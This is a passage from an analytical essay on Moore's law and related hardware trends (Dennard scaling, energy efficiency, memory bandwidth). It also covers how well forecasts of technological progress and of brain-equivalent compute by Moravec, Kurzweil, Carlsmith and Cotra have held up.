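Comparing a single straight line through 50 years of data with the two-year doubling line tests whether CPUs fell behind on average, but not when. The yearly means could show when the pace changed, and processor designers generally date the slowdown to around 2010. These means describe typical products rather than the largest ones, so they grow more slowly if manufacturers release many small, cheap models, even when the best manufacturing process is improving at the old pace. The slowdown that Koomey found therefore reflects which CPUs companies chose to sell, and manufacturing limits are probably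 only part of the cause.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of an online list of processors from 1970 to 2026, reached a milder conclusion. Transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years over the whole period. The doubling time was 2.08 years before 2009 and 2.44 years after, but the later chips varied so much that the difference could be chance. For the last decade alone, the doubling time was 1.87 years, also with a wide margin of error.

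These findings are compatible because they cover different sets of products. The early part of that list consists almost entirely of single-die CPUs, while the later part also includes phone chips, graphics processors and modules made of several dies. Koomey's chart includes only one kind of product. Probably, CPUs have fallen behind a two-year doubling while the biggest products sold as one "processor" have kept up with it, partly because manufacturers changed what they sell as a processor.

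### What a count per chip hides

A manufacturer can raise a chip's transistor count without shrinking the transistors, most simply by making the die larger. Larger dies accounted for a factor of 20 in Moore's 1975 analysis. Because die size affects the count, Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, recommends density, the number of transistors divided by the die area, as a better measure of how advanced a process is.

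Dies have reached the largest size the printing equipment allows, so manufacturers now join several in one package, as NVIDIA did with Blackwell. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, which came out two years earlier. At that rate, the number of transistors doubles in about a year and a half. Blackwell's density is 1.3 times Hopper's, and at that rate density doubles in about five years.

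Flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, has even higher transistor counts. The largest that Surf Wiki lists is 5.3 trillion, in a Micron "chip" that is a stack of 16 dies. Each die has 232 layers of memory cells, so a single layer of one die has about 1.4 billion transistors. Stacking fits more storage into a phone, but each layer adds manufacturing steps, so it does not make transistors cheaper in the way that printing smaller ones did.

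The names of manufacturing processes are no guide to transistor density either. In 1975 Moore could support his argument with the width of the lines on the chip, but today's process names, such as "3 nanometres", no longer correspond to any physical length. NVIDIA makes Blackwell on a process from the "4-nanometre" family. At its density of roughly 130 million transistors per square millimetre, each transistor, with its share of wiring and gaps, takes up a square about 88 nanometres wide on average. A move from 4 to 2 nanometres therefore doesn't imply four times the density, as it would if the names were measurements.

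### Why smaller transistors once ran faster on the same power

More transistors are useful only if a chip can power them all. For about 30 years it could, because of a relation that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues set out in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and reduce its voltage by the same factor:

1. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field is unchanged and the transistor works as before.
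2. Capacitance, the charge that the transistor's control electrode holds per volt, is proportional to the electrode's area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
3. The current through the transistor also falls by k. The thinner insulator raises it by k, but it depends on the square of the voltage, which lowers it by k².
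4. The delay of a switch is capacitance times voltage divided by current. It falls by k, so the chip can run k times faster.
5. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, and falls by k³.
6. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. The first falls by k³ and the second rises by k, so each transistor uses k² less power.
7. In the same area there is now room for k² times as many transistors. Power per unit area therefore stays constant.

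To double the number of transistors, engineers need a k of about 1.41. The new chip has twice as many transistors, each 1.41 times as fast, and draws the same power as the old one, so it performs 2.8 times as many switching operations per second and per joule. If each generation takes two years, both measures double every 16 months, close to House's figure of 18.

The result is remarkable because a smaller transistor was faster, cheaper and used less energy, whereas a faster car normally burns more fuel. Dennard scaling produced much of what people remember as Moore's law, in particular computers that ran old programs faster every year.

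### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rules treat a transistor that is off as carrying no current. In reality a little always leaks, and the amount depends on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. In real transistors, lowering the threshold by 70 to 100 millivolts usually increases the leakage tenfold. A transistor that shut off more sharply could have a lower threshold without leaking more, but thermodynamics sets a minimum of 60 millivolts per tenfold increase at room temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not lower that minimum.

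For a long time this made no practical difference, because thresholds were so high that leakage could grow many times over and still be a tiny part of a chip's power. By the early 2000s that margin was gone. One more step of Dennard scaling would reduce a threshold of 0.4 volts to 0.28 volts. If every 80 millivolts makes a tenfold difference, leakage would increase about 30 times in each of a chip's hundreds of millions of transistors. Engineers could keep the threshold and lower only the supply voltage, but then the transistors would barely turn on and would switch slowly. The insulating layer was also now only a few atoms thick, so current began to leak through it. Supply voltages therefore stayed at around one volt.

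If the voltage stays fixed, the energy of one switch falls only by a factor of k with each generation, not k³. If designers keep the clock speed constant, power per unit area then rises by a factor of k, or 41% when the number of transistors doubles. If they also raise the clock speed by a factor of k, power per unit area doubles. After three such generations, the same area would produce eight times as much heat.

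Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to about 2006 and puts the practical ceiling at around 4 gigahertz (billion cycles a second). Intel had already cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. Clock speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years between 1971, when the 4004 ran at up to 740 kilohertz, and 2004. At that pace, a processor in 2026 would run at nearly 900 gigahertz.

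Designers still got more transistors with each generation, and used them to put several complete processors, called cores, on one chip. AMD sold its first dual-core server processor in 2005. Its latest has up to 256 cores, according to TechSpot's *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series with up to 256 cores* (2026). That is seven doublings in 21 years, or one every three years. The organisation behind SPEC CPU, a standard speed test, had to redesign much of its 2017 edition around the shift to multiple cores. ServeTheHome notes that no comparable change has happened since.

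Extra cores help only with work that can be divided. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, 256 cores speed it up less than 19-fold, and no number of cores could speed it up more than 20-fold. Work that cannot be divided depends on the speed of a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, and single-thread speed shows the sharpest break in the record. It grew 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018, according to figures that Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* quotes from a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson. That slowdown lengthened the doubling time from 20 months to 23 years.

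The work of a neural network is unusually easy to split into parallel tasks because its multiplications are mostly independent, so AI largely escaped this problem. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.32 years, slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. But these figures are for speed per chip, and the chips have also become larger and draw more power, so the end of Dennard scaling affects AI through the cost of electricity.

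### Computations per joule

Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend that began before the microchip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives about 100 joules per operation for the vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s and picojoules for AI chips such as NVIDIA's P100, from 2016. Going from 100 joules to one picojoule takes 46 or 47 doublings, or about one every year and a half over 70 years.

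The trend began with vacuum tubes, so Dennard scaling can't explain all of it. Engineers moved from tubes to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits, and efficiency rose at a similar rate throughout. This is the best historical evidence that efficiency can keep doubling after the technology behind it is replaced.

Energy efficiency kept improving after Dennard scaling ended, but more slowly. Koomey and the engineer Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time after 2000 had risen to about 2.6 years. Over a decade, efficiency would grow 83-fold at the old pace but only 14-fold at the new one. The pace after 2005 may have been slower still, because the 2.6-year figure includes a few years when voltages were still falling.

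The doubling time of 2.6 years since 2000 is still shorter than shrinking transistors alone would provide. At a fixed voltage, the energy used per switch falls by a factor of 1.41 with each generation. If a generation takes two years, efficiency would double only every four years. Roughly a third of the doublings since 2000 must therefore have come from other sources, such as better circuits and processor designs.

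The Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by measured efficiency, provides a separate check. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient machine went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years. Progress sped up for a few years after 2019, when machines with graphics processors moved up the list, but the most recent lists showed little improvement. The overall rate supports Koomey and Naffziger's figure, because it comes from whole systems running a real test rather than from chip specifications. AI chips have improved somewhat faster, by about 40% a year according to Epoch AI.

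This slowdown matters for the argument that large machines will shrink to the size of a phone. Going from the megawatt machine in the earlier example to a phone took 18 doublings in operations per joule. That many doublings would take 28 years at the pace Koomey first measured, and 47 years at 2.6 years per doubling.

### Memory falls behind

A processor holds the data it needs most often in cache, fast memory on the same die. Most of the transistors in a modern microprocessor are in its caches, according to Surf Wiki. The chip's overall transistor density therefore depends heavily on the size of its memory cells, which have almost stopped shrinking.

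The usual cell has six transistors and stores one bit. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's processors, reduced the cell's area from 0.027 square micrometres in its "7-nanometre" process to 0.021 in its "5-nanometre" process. The area stayed the same in the main version of the "3-nanometre" process, although TSMC advertised a 1.6-fold increase in the density of logic, the circuits that calculate. On a die that is half cache and half logic, that increase reduces the total area by only 19%. Cells are hard to shrink because small transistors differ from one another at random, and a cell loses its bit if its six transistors are too badly matched.

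Main memory has a different problem because DRAM, the usual kind, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. Brooks explains that ordinary digital circuits could shrink so far because they only have to distinguish yes from no, and half as much current can represent a "yes" just as well. But storing a given amount of energy takes a given amount of material. For this reason, Moore had already singled out capacitors in 1965 as components that integration would not help much. A DRAM capacitor can hold less charge than its predecessors, but it still has to hold enough for a circuit at the far end of a long wire to detect.

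Memory capacity nevertheless grew quickly for decades. Manufacturers quadrupled the number of bits per chip with each generation, from 16,384 to 65,536 and onward, on a schedule that Brooks describes as regular but slightly slowing. Bandwidth never grew as fast as arithmetic speed. The growth rates that Gholami and colleagues measured for server chips correspond to peak arithmetic speed doubling every 1.3 years, memory bandwidth every 3 years and the bandwidth of links between chips every 4 years. The number of operations a chip could perform for each byte it received from memory thus doubled about every 2.2 years.

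Geometry explains much of this. Smaller transistors let more arithmetic circuits fit on a die of the same size, but data must still pass through metal contacts that are thousands of times larger than a transistor and shrink far more slowly. Designers long compensated by putting more cache on the die, so that the processor had to fetch less from outside. Cache cells have now nearly stopped shrinking, so adding more cache takes up more silicon each time. Designers have turned instead to stacking memory and placing it right next to the processor, which makes the package more expensive.

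### Which doublings held

| Quantity | Doubling time | Period | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips | 1 year | 1959–1975 | Slower, as Moore forecast |
| Transistors per CPU | about 2 years | 1970s to about 2010 | Slower |
| Transistors per package, largest products | about 2 years | 1970s to the present | Continuing, with several dies per package |
| Clock speed | 2.7 years | 1971 to about 2005 | Almost no growth |
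| Speed of a single thread | 20 months | 1980s to early 2000s | 23 years at the 2018 rate |
| Computations per joule | 1.57 years | 1940s to about 2000 | About 2.6 years |
| Memory bandwidth of server chips | 3 years | About the last 20 years | Continuing |

Moore's claim about the number of components has held longest, partly because manufacturers have the most ways to satisfy it. They can shrink transistors, enlarge the die, stack layers or put two dies in a package and count them as one. They have fewer options for raising clock speed or reducing the energy of each switch, and those trends broke within a few years of each other once they could no longer lower the voltage.

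The transistor count is therefore the wrong figure in the table for estimating when an AI system will fit into a smaller machine. Power and memory bandwidth limit a phone or desktop computer first. Energy efficiency and memory bandwidth have been doubling every two and a half to three years, so a thousandfold improvement takes 26 to 30 years, not the 15 it would take if they doubled every 18 months.

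## How forecasts made from the trend have turned out

A forecaster has to pick a trend and extend it without knowing whether it is about to break. Researchers can measure how often this works by fitting a forecasting rule to the early part of a record and comparing its forecasts with the later data.

### Forecasting with the later data hidden

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested forecasts of progress in 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium and beer, using records that covered 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by inflation-adjusted unit cost. From each possible starting year, they fitted a rule to the earlier data and forecast the later years. They measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of forecast and actual cost, so a forecast of double the actual cost counted as much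 as a forecast of half.

In their version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If Wright's law is right, waiting is not enough to bring the cost down, because manufacturers also have to keep making more.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The near-tie has a simple explanation, which an earlier researcher, Sahal, had suggested. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating time gives

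cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law. In almost every record, production had grown roughly exponentially, so the two laws described nearly the same curve. A follow-up test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both has therefore not confirmed it independently.

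Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every year and cost halving every two years. If yearly output then levels off, the next doubling of cumulative production takes two years, and the ones after it take four, eight and sixteen. Moore's law still predicts that cost will halve every two years. Under Wright's law each halving takes two doublings of cumulative production, so the next halving takes six years and the one after that takes 24. The evidence is weakest for this situation because the records contain few cases of falling production.

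Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combined time and cumulative production. It matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A rule with more adjustable parameters can fit random variation in past data as well as the trend.

### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bars on such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which moves each year by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The effect of each shock is permanent, so forecast errors accumulate, whereas fitting a straight line to the record assumes that the effect of a bad year soon disappears.

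The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average change over the last m years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost, τ years ahead, is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The second term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. For a ten-year forecast, the expected squared error with a record of five yearly changes is about four and a half times as large as with a record of 37.

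In real data, good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which widens the range further. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a correlation parameter, which they set at 0.63 for every technology. In their data, the cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 a year, meaning that it halved about every 1.4 years, and K was 0.24. With 37 yearly changes, their method gives these forecasts:

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range |
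|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 3- to 55-fold |
| 10 | 150-fold | 15- to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590- to 820,000-fold |

In terms of dates, a ten-year forecast could be off by four to five years either way, and a 20-year forecast by about seven, even for one of the longest and steadiest records in the collection. The cost of memory chips fell almost as fast, with a drift of −0.45, but K was 0.38, so the ten-year forecast ranges from about a 2-fold to a 3,500-fold fall in cost. Memory prices stagnated after about 2010. Technologies that improved faster generally had larger shocks, which made their costs harder to forecast.

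Farmer and Lafond tested the method on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five years of changes and extending up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

The test probably overstates how well extrapolation works, because it includes only the 53 technologies whose costs fell significantly over their whole record. It leaves out the other 13, including nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude.

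### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasts of machine intelligence add a step to this. They take the brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for intelligence, estimate that amount, and extend a price trend to the date when a computer that powerful becomes affordable. This estimate serves as R, the requirement in the argument from doubling. Even if the hardware is available by that date, machine intelligence may not be achieved, or it may be achieved for a reason other than the one the forecaster gave.

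In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

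Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nothing in the argument independently establishes that fraction.

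The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a higher target. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used 10^16 as the rate needed to reproduce its functions.

The most thorough estimate is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. The main estimate ran from 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), shows where the four orders of magnitude come from:

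- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
- Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, depending on how much detail matters.

Multiplying the low values gives 10^13, and the high values give 10^17. The last factor contributes half the spread, and more brain scans would not determine its value, because neuroscientists do not know which details of a neuron's behaviour affect what the brain can do. Some neural-network models of single neurons are so elaborate that using them for the whole brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary.

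Moravec's retina method has the same problem. The retina anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light as well as detecting edges, and neural networks that predict its output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain multiplies the estimate by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Together these choices give totals from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

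Carlsmith was also estimating an amount of computing that would be enough, rather than the minimum needed. Counting the bricks in a bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 for brain compute is 13 doublings, or about 27 years if operations per dollar double every two years. Anyone who uses brain compute to forecast a single year has therefore chosen an estimate from within that range.

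### Whether the hardware arrived on time

Moravec listed his forecasts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations a second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in ten years. When no such project appeared, he forecast later dates, based on cheaper machines, and twice raised his estimate for the brain. The table compares his later forecasts and Kurzweil's with the hardware of the time.

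| Forecast | Operations per second | Price and date | What hardware delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | One supercomputer, late 1990s | A few times 10^12 in 1998 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000, 2020 to 2030 | 10^14 in 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000, 2020s | 2 × 10^13 in 2020, 6 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000, about 2020 | 2 × 10^13 in 2020 |
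| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | A personal computer, about 2020 | 2 × 10^13 per $1,000 in 2020 |

The 10^14 in the second row is Carlsmith's figure for NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000. The $1,000 figures come from gaming cards at their launch prices. The RTX 3090 of 2020 delivered over 35 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $1,499, and the RTX 5080 of 2025 delivered 56 trillion for $999. The RTX 5080 is about twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, which puts it above Moravec's 10^14.

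Measured by peak arithmetic, Moravec's 1998 forecast came true in the middle of the decade he named. But he was forecasting general-purpose instructions, which he distinguished from specialized computation, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only a thousand for anything else. An ordinary processor with 16 cores at 5 gigahertz, completing four instructions per cycle in each core, executes about 3 × 10^11 instructions a second, roughly 1/300 of what he forecast. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on whether intelligence needs general-purpose instructions or mostly multiplication. Neural networks need mostly multiplication, which favors Moravec's forecast, although he did not argue for it on those grounds.

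Moravec's forecast for memory did not come true. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS and argued that the brain had the same ratio, with 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less. Holding 100 terabytes in fast memory would take five racks of 72 Rubin chips each.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts missed by far more. In 2020, $1,000 bought about 1/400 of the computing power he had forecast in 2005 and 1/800 of what he had forecast in 1999, a shortfall of roughly nine or ten doublings. He missed by more partly because his target was higher and partly because of the pace he assumed. Both he and Moravec had watched the doubling time shrink. By Moravec's account, it fell from 24 months after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He thought it might shrink further, but clock speeds stopped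 rising shortly afterwards.

Moravec's date could still be right despite the slowdown because his target was lower than Kurzweil's. If $1,000 bought 500 MIPS in 1998, reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. That would happen in about 2016 with doubling every year, 2024 with doubling every 18 months and 2033 with doubling every two years. Kurzweil's 1999 target needs between seven and eight doublings beyond Moravec's, which take over 11 years even at 18 months each.

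In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the compute available to *train* an AI system rather than the price of a machine to run one.

Cotra assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion. Together these imply a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to the 5 × 10^26 used by the largest run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary. Cotra probably somewhat underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs for three years at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate delivers about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, three times Cotra's figure, excluding the cost of electricity and the rest of the data centre.

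### Whether intelligence came with the hardware

Supercomputers passed 10^12 operations a second in the 1990s, as Moravec had expected 20 years earlier, and none of them had anything like human intelligence. By then he had raised the requirement a hundredfold, with good reason, because the retina calculation was more careful than the comparison of switching rates it replaced. But a forecast can't be proved wrong if the forecaster raises the target whenever the hardware reaches it.

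In a 1998 article, Moravec argued that AI had failed to progress because researchers had spent 30 years using machines of about 1 MIPS. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but research groups used the savings to buy more machines rather than more powerful ones. After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles over long distances. On this view, AI abilities appear when researchers can afford enough computing power.

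That was a better guide to the next 25 years than the view of John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, that existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec also foresaw that large computers "at the factory" would train programs on big collections of data, then copy the results to many smaller machines, which is how companies now distribute language models. He described human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. AI systems have since produced major new mathematics, while robots are still less reliable than people at ordinary physical work.

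Moravec was wrong about who would pay. He expected human-level AI to wait until its "brain" cost about $1,000, because he thought it unlikely that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any human can do. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single training run, because one trained model can serve millions of customers. The most capable systems therefore appeared in data centres, and we can infer little from their arrival about when equally capable ones will fit in a home computer.

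Kurzweil's forecast of what machines would be able to do has so far held up better than the assumptions about hardware and software behind it. He forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. People were mistaking language models for humans in short conversations well before that date, but the hardware was hundreds of times more expensive than he had assumed. He had also expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, but developers got it by training neural networks on text.

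These models also need much less compute to run than Kurzweil assumed. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens a second performs about 7 × 10^12 operations a second, less than a thousandth of the 10^16 he estimated for the whole brain. This shows that a machine can acquire a valuable part of human ability long before it matches the brain's total computation, though it does not refute his estimate, because writing is only part of what a brain does. Kurzweil's date for conversation may therefore look accurate even though two of the steps that led to it were wrong.

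Cotra's forecast is the easiest to examine because she stated each assumption separately. She estimated the training compute for a "transformative" AI system in six ways. Some started from the brain's compute and the length of training, and one counted all the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. She then calculated when higher spending and better chips and algorithms would make that much effective compute affordable. Her median estimate was the early 2050s.

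Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these assumptions with later data and finds that the main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3-fold a year, but it improved 3-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. She started mainly from the 16-month halving time for image recognition that Lu also uses, then chose a slower rate because she thought researchers had optimised for a narrow benchmark and would progress more slowly on a broad goal. Alexander argues that the benchmark instead understated progress on broader goals, because it was an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

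The effect on the date is easy to calculate. By Alexander's figures, the model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, against an actual 10.7-fold, and the distance to cover was about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, this takes 22 years at the forecast pace and 12 at the actual one. Correcting only the algorithmic rate gives 13 years. (Cotra's own date was later than 22 years would suggest because the model has spending grow more slowly after 2025.)

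The critic Nostalgebraist had objected that the report merely restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough doublings any requirement becomes affordable. The objection is logically fair but has mattered little, because chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, which accounts for only a sixth of the doublings in a 10.7-fold increase. Spending, longer training runs and better algorithms supplied the rest, and so most of the doublings that brought the date forward.

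*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a stronger objection, that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the difficult part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts that her report should make anyone much more certain about when such AI will arrive. Alexander replies that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

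That reply shows that the model is stable, but it doesn't show that the central estimate is right. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, however, overestimating the requirement tenfold delays the forecast by only about a year. Nobody can yet check the estimate of the requirement itself. Alexander reports that the model, revised with up-to-date growth rates, predicts human-level AI in 2030, but the revision relies on later data and so doesn't count as a successful forecast.

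### Forecasts that progress would soon stop

Experts have also been too cautious. In March 1949 a panel in *Popular Mechanics* predicted that a computer as powerful as ENIAC would someday need only 1,500 vacuum tubes and weigh 3,000 pounds. ENIAC had 17,468 tubes and weighed 60,000 pounds. The panel extrapolated sensibly from vacuum tubes but ignored the transistor, which already existed.

Moravec describes two later waves of pessimism about chips. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, engineers warned that these were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them, that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would spoil the components, and that chips would overheat. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, placed the impurities more precisely and lowered the voltage. Research laboratories had been working on many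 of these solutions for years, but the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting the existing process.

In 1996, articles in scientific magazines and newspapers suggested that progress might end within a decade because of the cost of factories, the leakage of electrons through ever thinner barriers, crowded wiring and heat. Transistor counts kept doubling, but the warning was roughly right about speed. About ten years later, leakage and heat ended Dennard scaling, and clock speeds stopped rising.

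In January 2000 two Hewlett-Packard scientists gave a more quantitative version, calculating that the number of electrons needed to switch a transistor would fall from about 1,000 to eight by 2010 and to less than one by 2020. The industry would therefore meet fundamental barriers sometime after 2010. They also projected that a factory might cost $30 billion to $50 billion by 2010, and urged a switch to quantum devices assembled chemically. Moravec also expected quantum components to start replacing conventional ones within about a decade.

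None of this happened on schedule. Manufacturers still make their chips from silicon field-effect transistors, and even in 2021 the most expensive factories cost about $20 billion. The physics behind the electron count was sound for a transistor whose dimensions and voltage all kept shrinking together, but nobody built that transistor. Engineers stopped lowering the voltage and later wrapped the controlling electrode around a raised fin of silicon, which lets the transistor hold more charge in the same area.

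In 2021 Veedrac used this history of false alarms on the forum LessWrong to argue that scaling had further to run. The essay's main evidence was a chart showing that transistor density had followed a straight line for 50 years, doubling every 2.5 years. The essay also gave the total gain as over 30 million-fold, but that rate gives only about a million-fold. The industry's roadmap implied about 10^9 transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of NVIDIA's then-current chips. After that, manufacturers could stack layers of circuits, switch to a denser kind of memory and build larger machines. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites the essay's estimate of a further 20- to 100-fold gain in density, but the paper's own model predicts that graphics chips will plateau between 2027 and 2035.

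One commenter objected that transistor density was the wrong quantity. He argued that power already limited AI chips, so doubling the transistors without halving the energy each one uses would only leave more of the chip idle, and that stacking layers would make the heat harder to remove. Veedrac answered that designers could run more transistors at lower speeds, where each operation takes less energy, and that cooling was not yet a physical barrier, but conceded in the essay's closing note that it should have dealt with energy efficiency. Another reader warned that memory was the more urgent problem, since its capacitors had almost stopped shrinking. Veedrac had already called memory the more likely short-term obstacle in the essay.

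Five years later, the density forecast is behind schedule. If Rubin's two dies are about the size of Blackwell's, Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about four times the essay's starting figure, and density would have to rise nearly fivefold again by 2028 to meet the forecast. The commenter gave a 65% chance of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. At the 40% annual growth that Epoch AI measures, the gain by then would be about ninefold.

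## What it costs to keep the doublings coming

Chipmakers and their suppliers paid for every doubling in the record, and each one cost more than the last. Anyone who extends the trend for another 20 years also assumes that somebody will keep increasing that spending.

### Research effort per doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

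Nobody has a headcount of the people who worked on transistors, so the economists started from money. As their 2017 working paper explains, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired. They did not measure progress year by year, but assumed that the transistor count doubled every two years throughout, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Then

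research productivity = growth rate of the transistor count / effective number of researchers.

If the growth rate of transistor counts is assumed constant from 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its initial level, an average decline of 6.8% a year, because the number of researchers rose 18-fold. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep doubling transistor counts every two. At 2014's productivity, a doubling would have taken 36 years with the research effort of 1971.

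The 18-fold figure depends on which research counts. Three quarters of Intel's patents in 1970 were for semiconductors, but only 8% in 2010. Weighting each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents gives an 8-fold rise, and another way of adding up the companies gives 26-fold. Intel alone gives 347-fold, but it was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its own growth. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but growth in CPU transistor counts slowed after about 2010, so research productivity probably fell further than the calculation implies.

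### Counting ideas

The formula treats going from one billion transistors to two billion as the same achievement as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* suggests it is unsurprising that the later step takes more people, since chips are already 32 million times as dense as in 1970. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same data imply a 64,000-fold rise in research productivity if each idea is assumed to add a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage.

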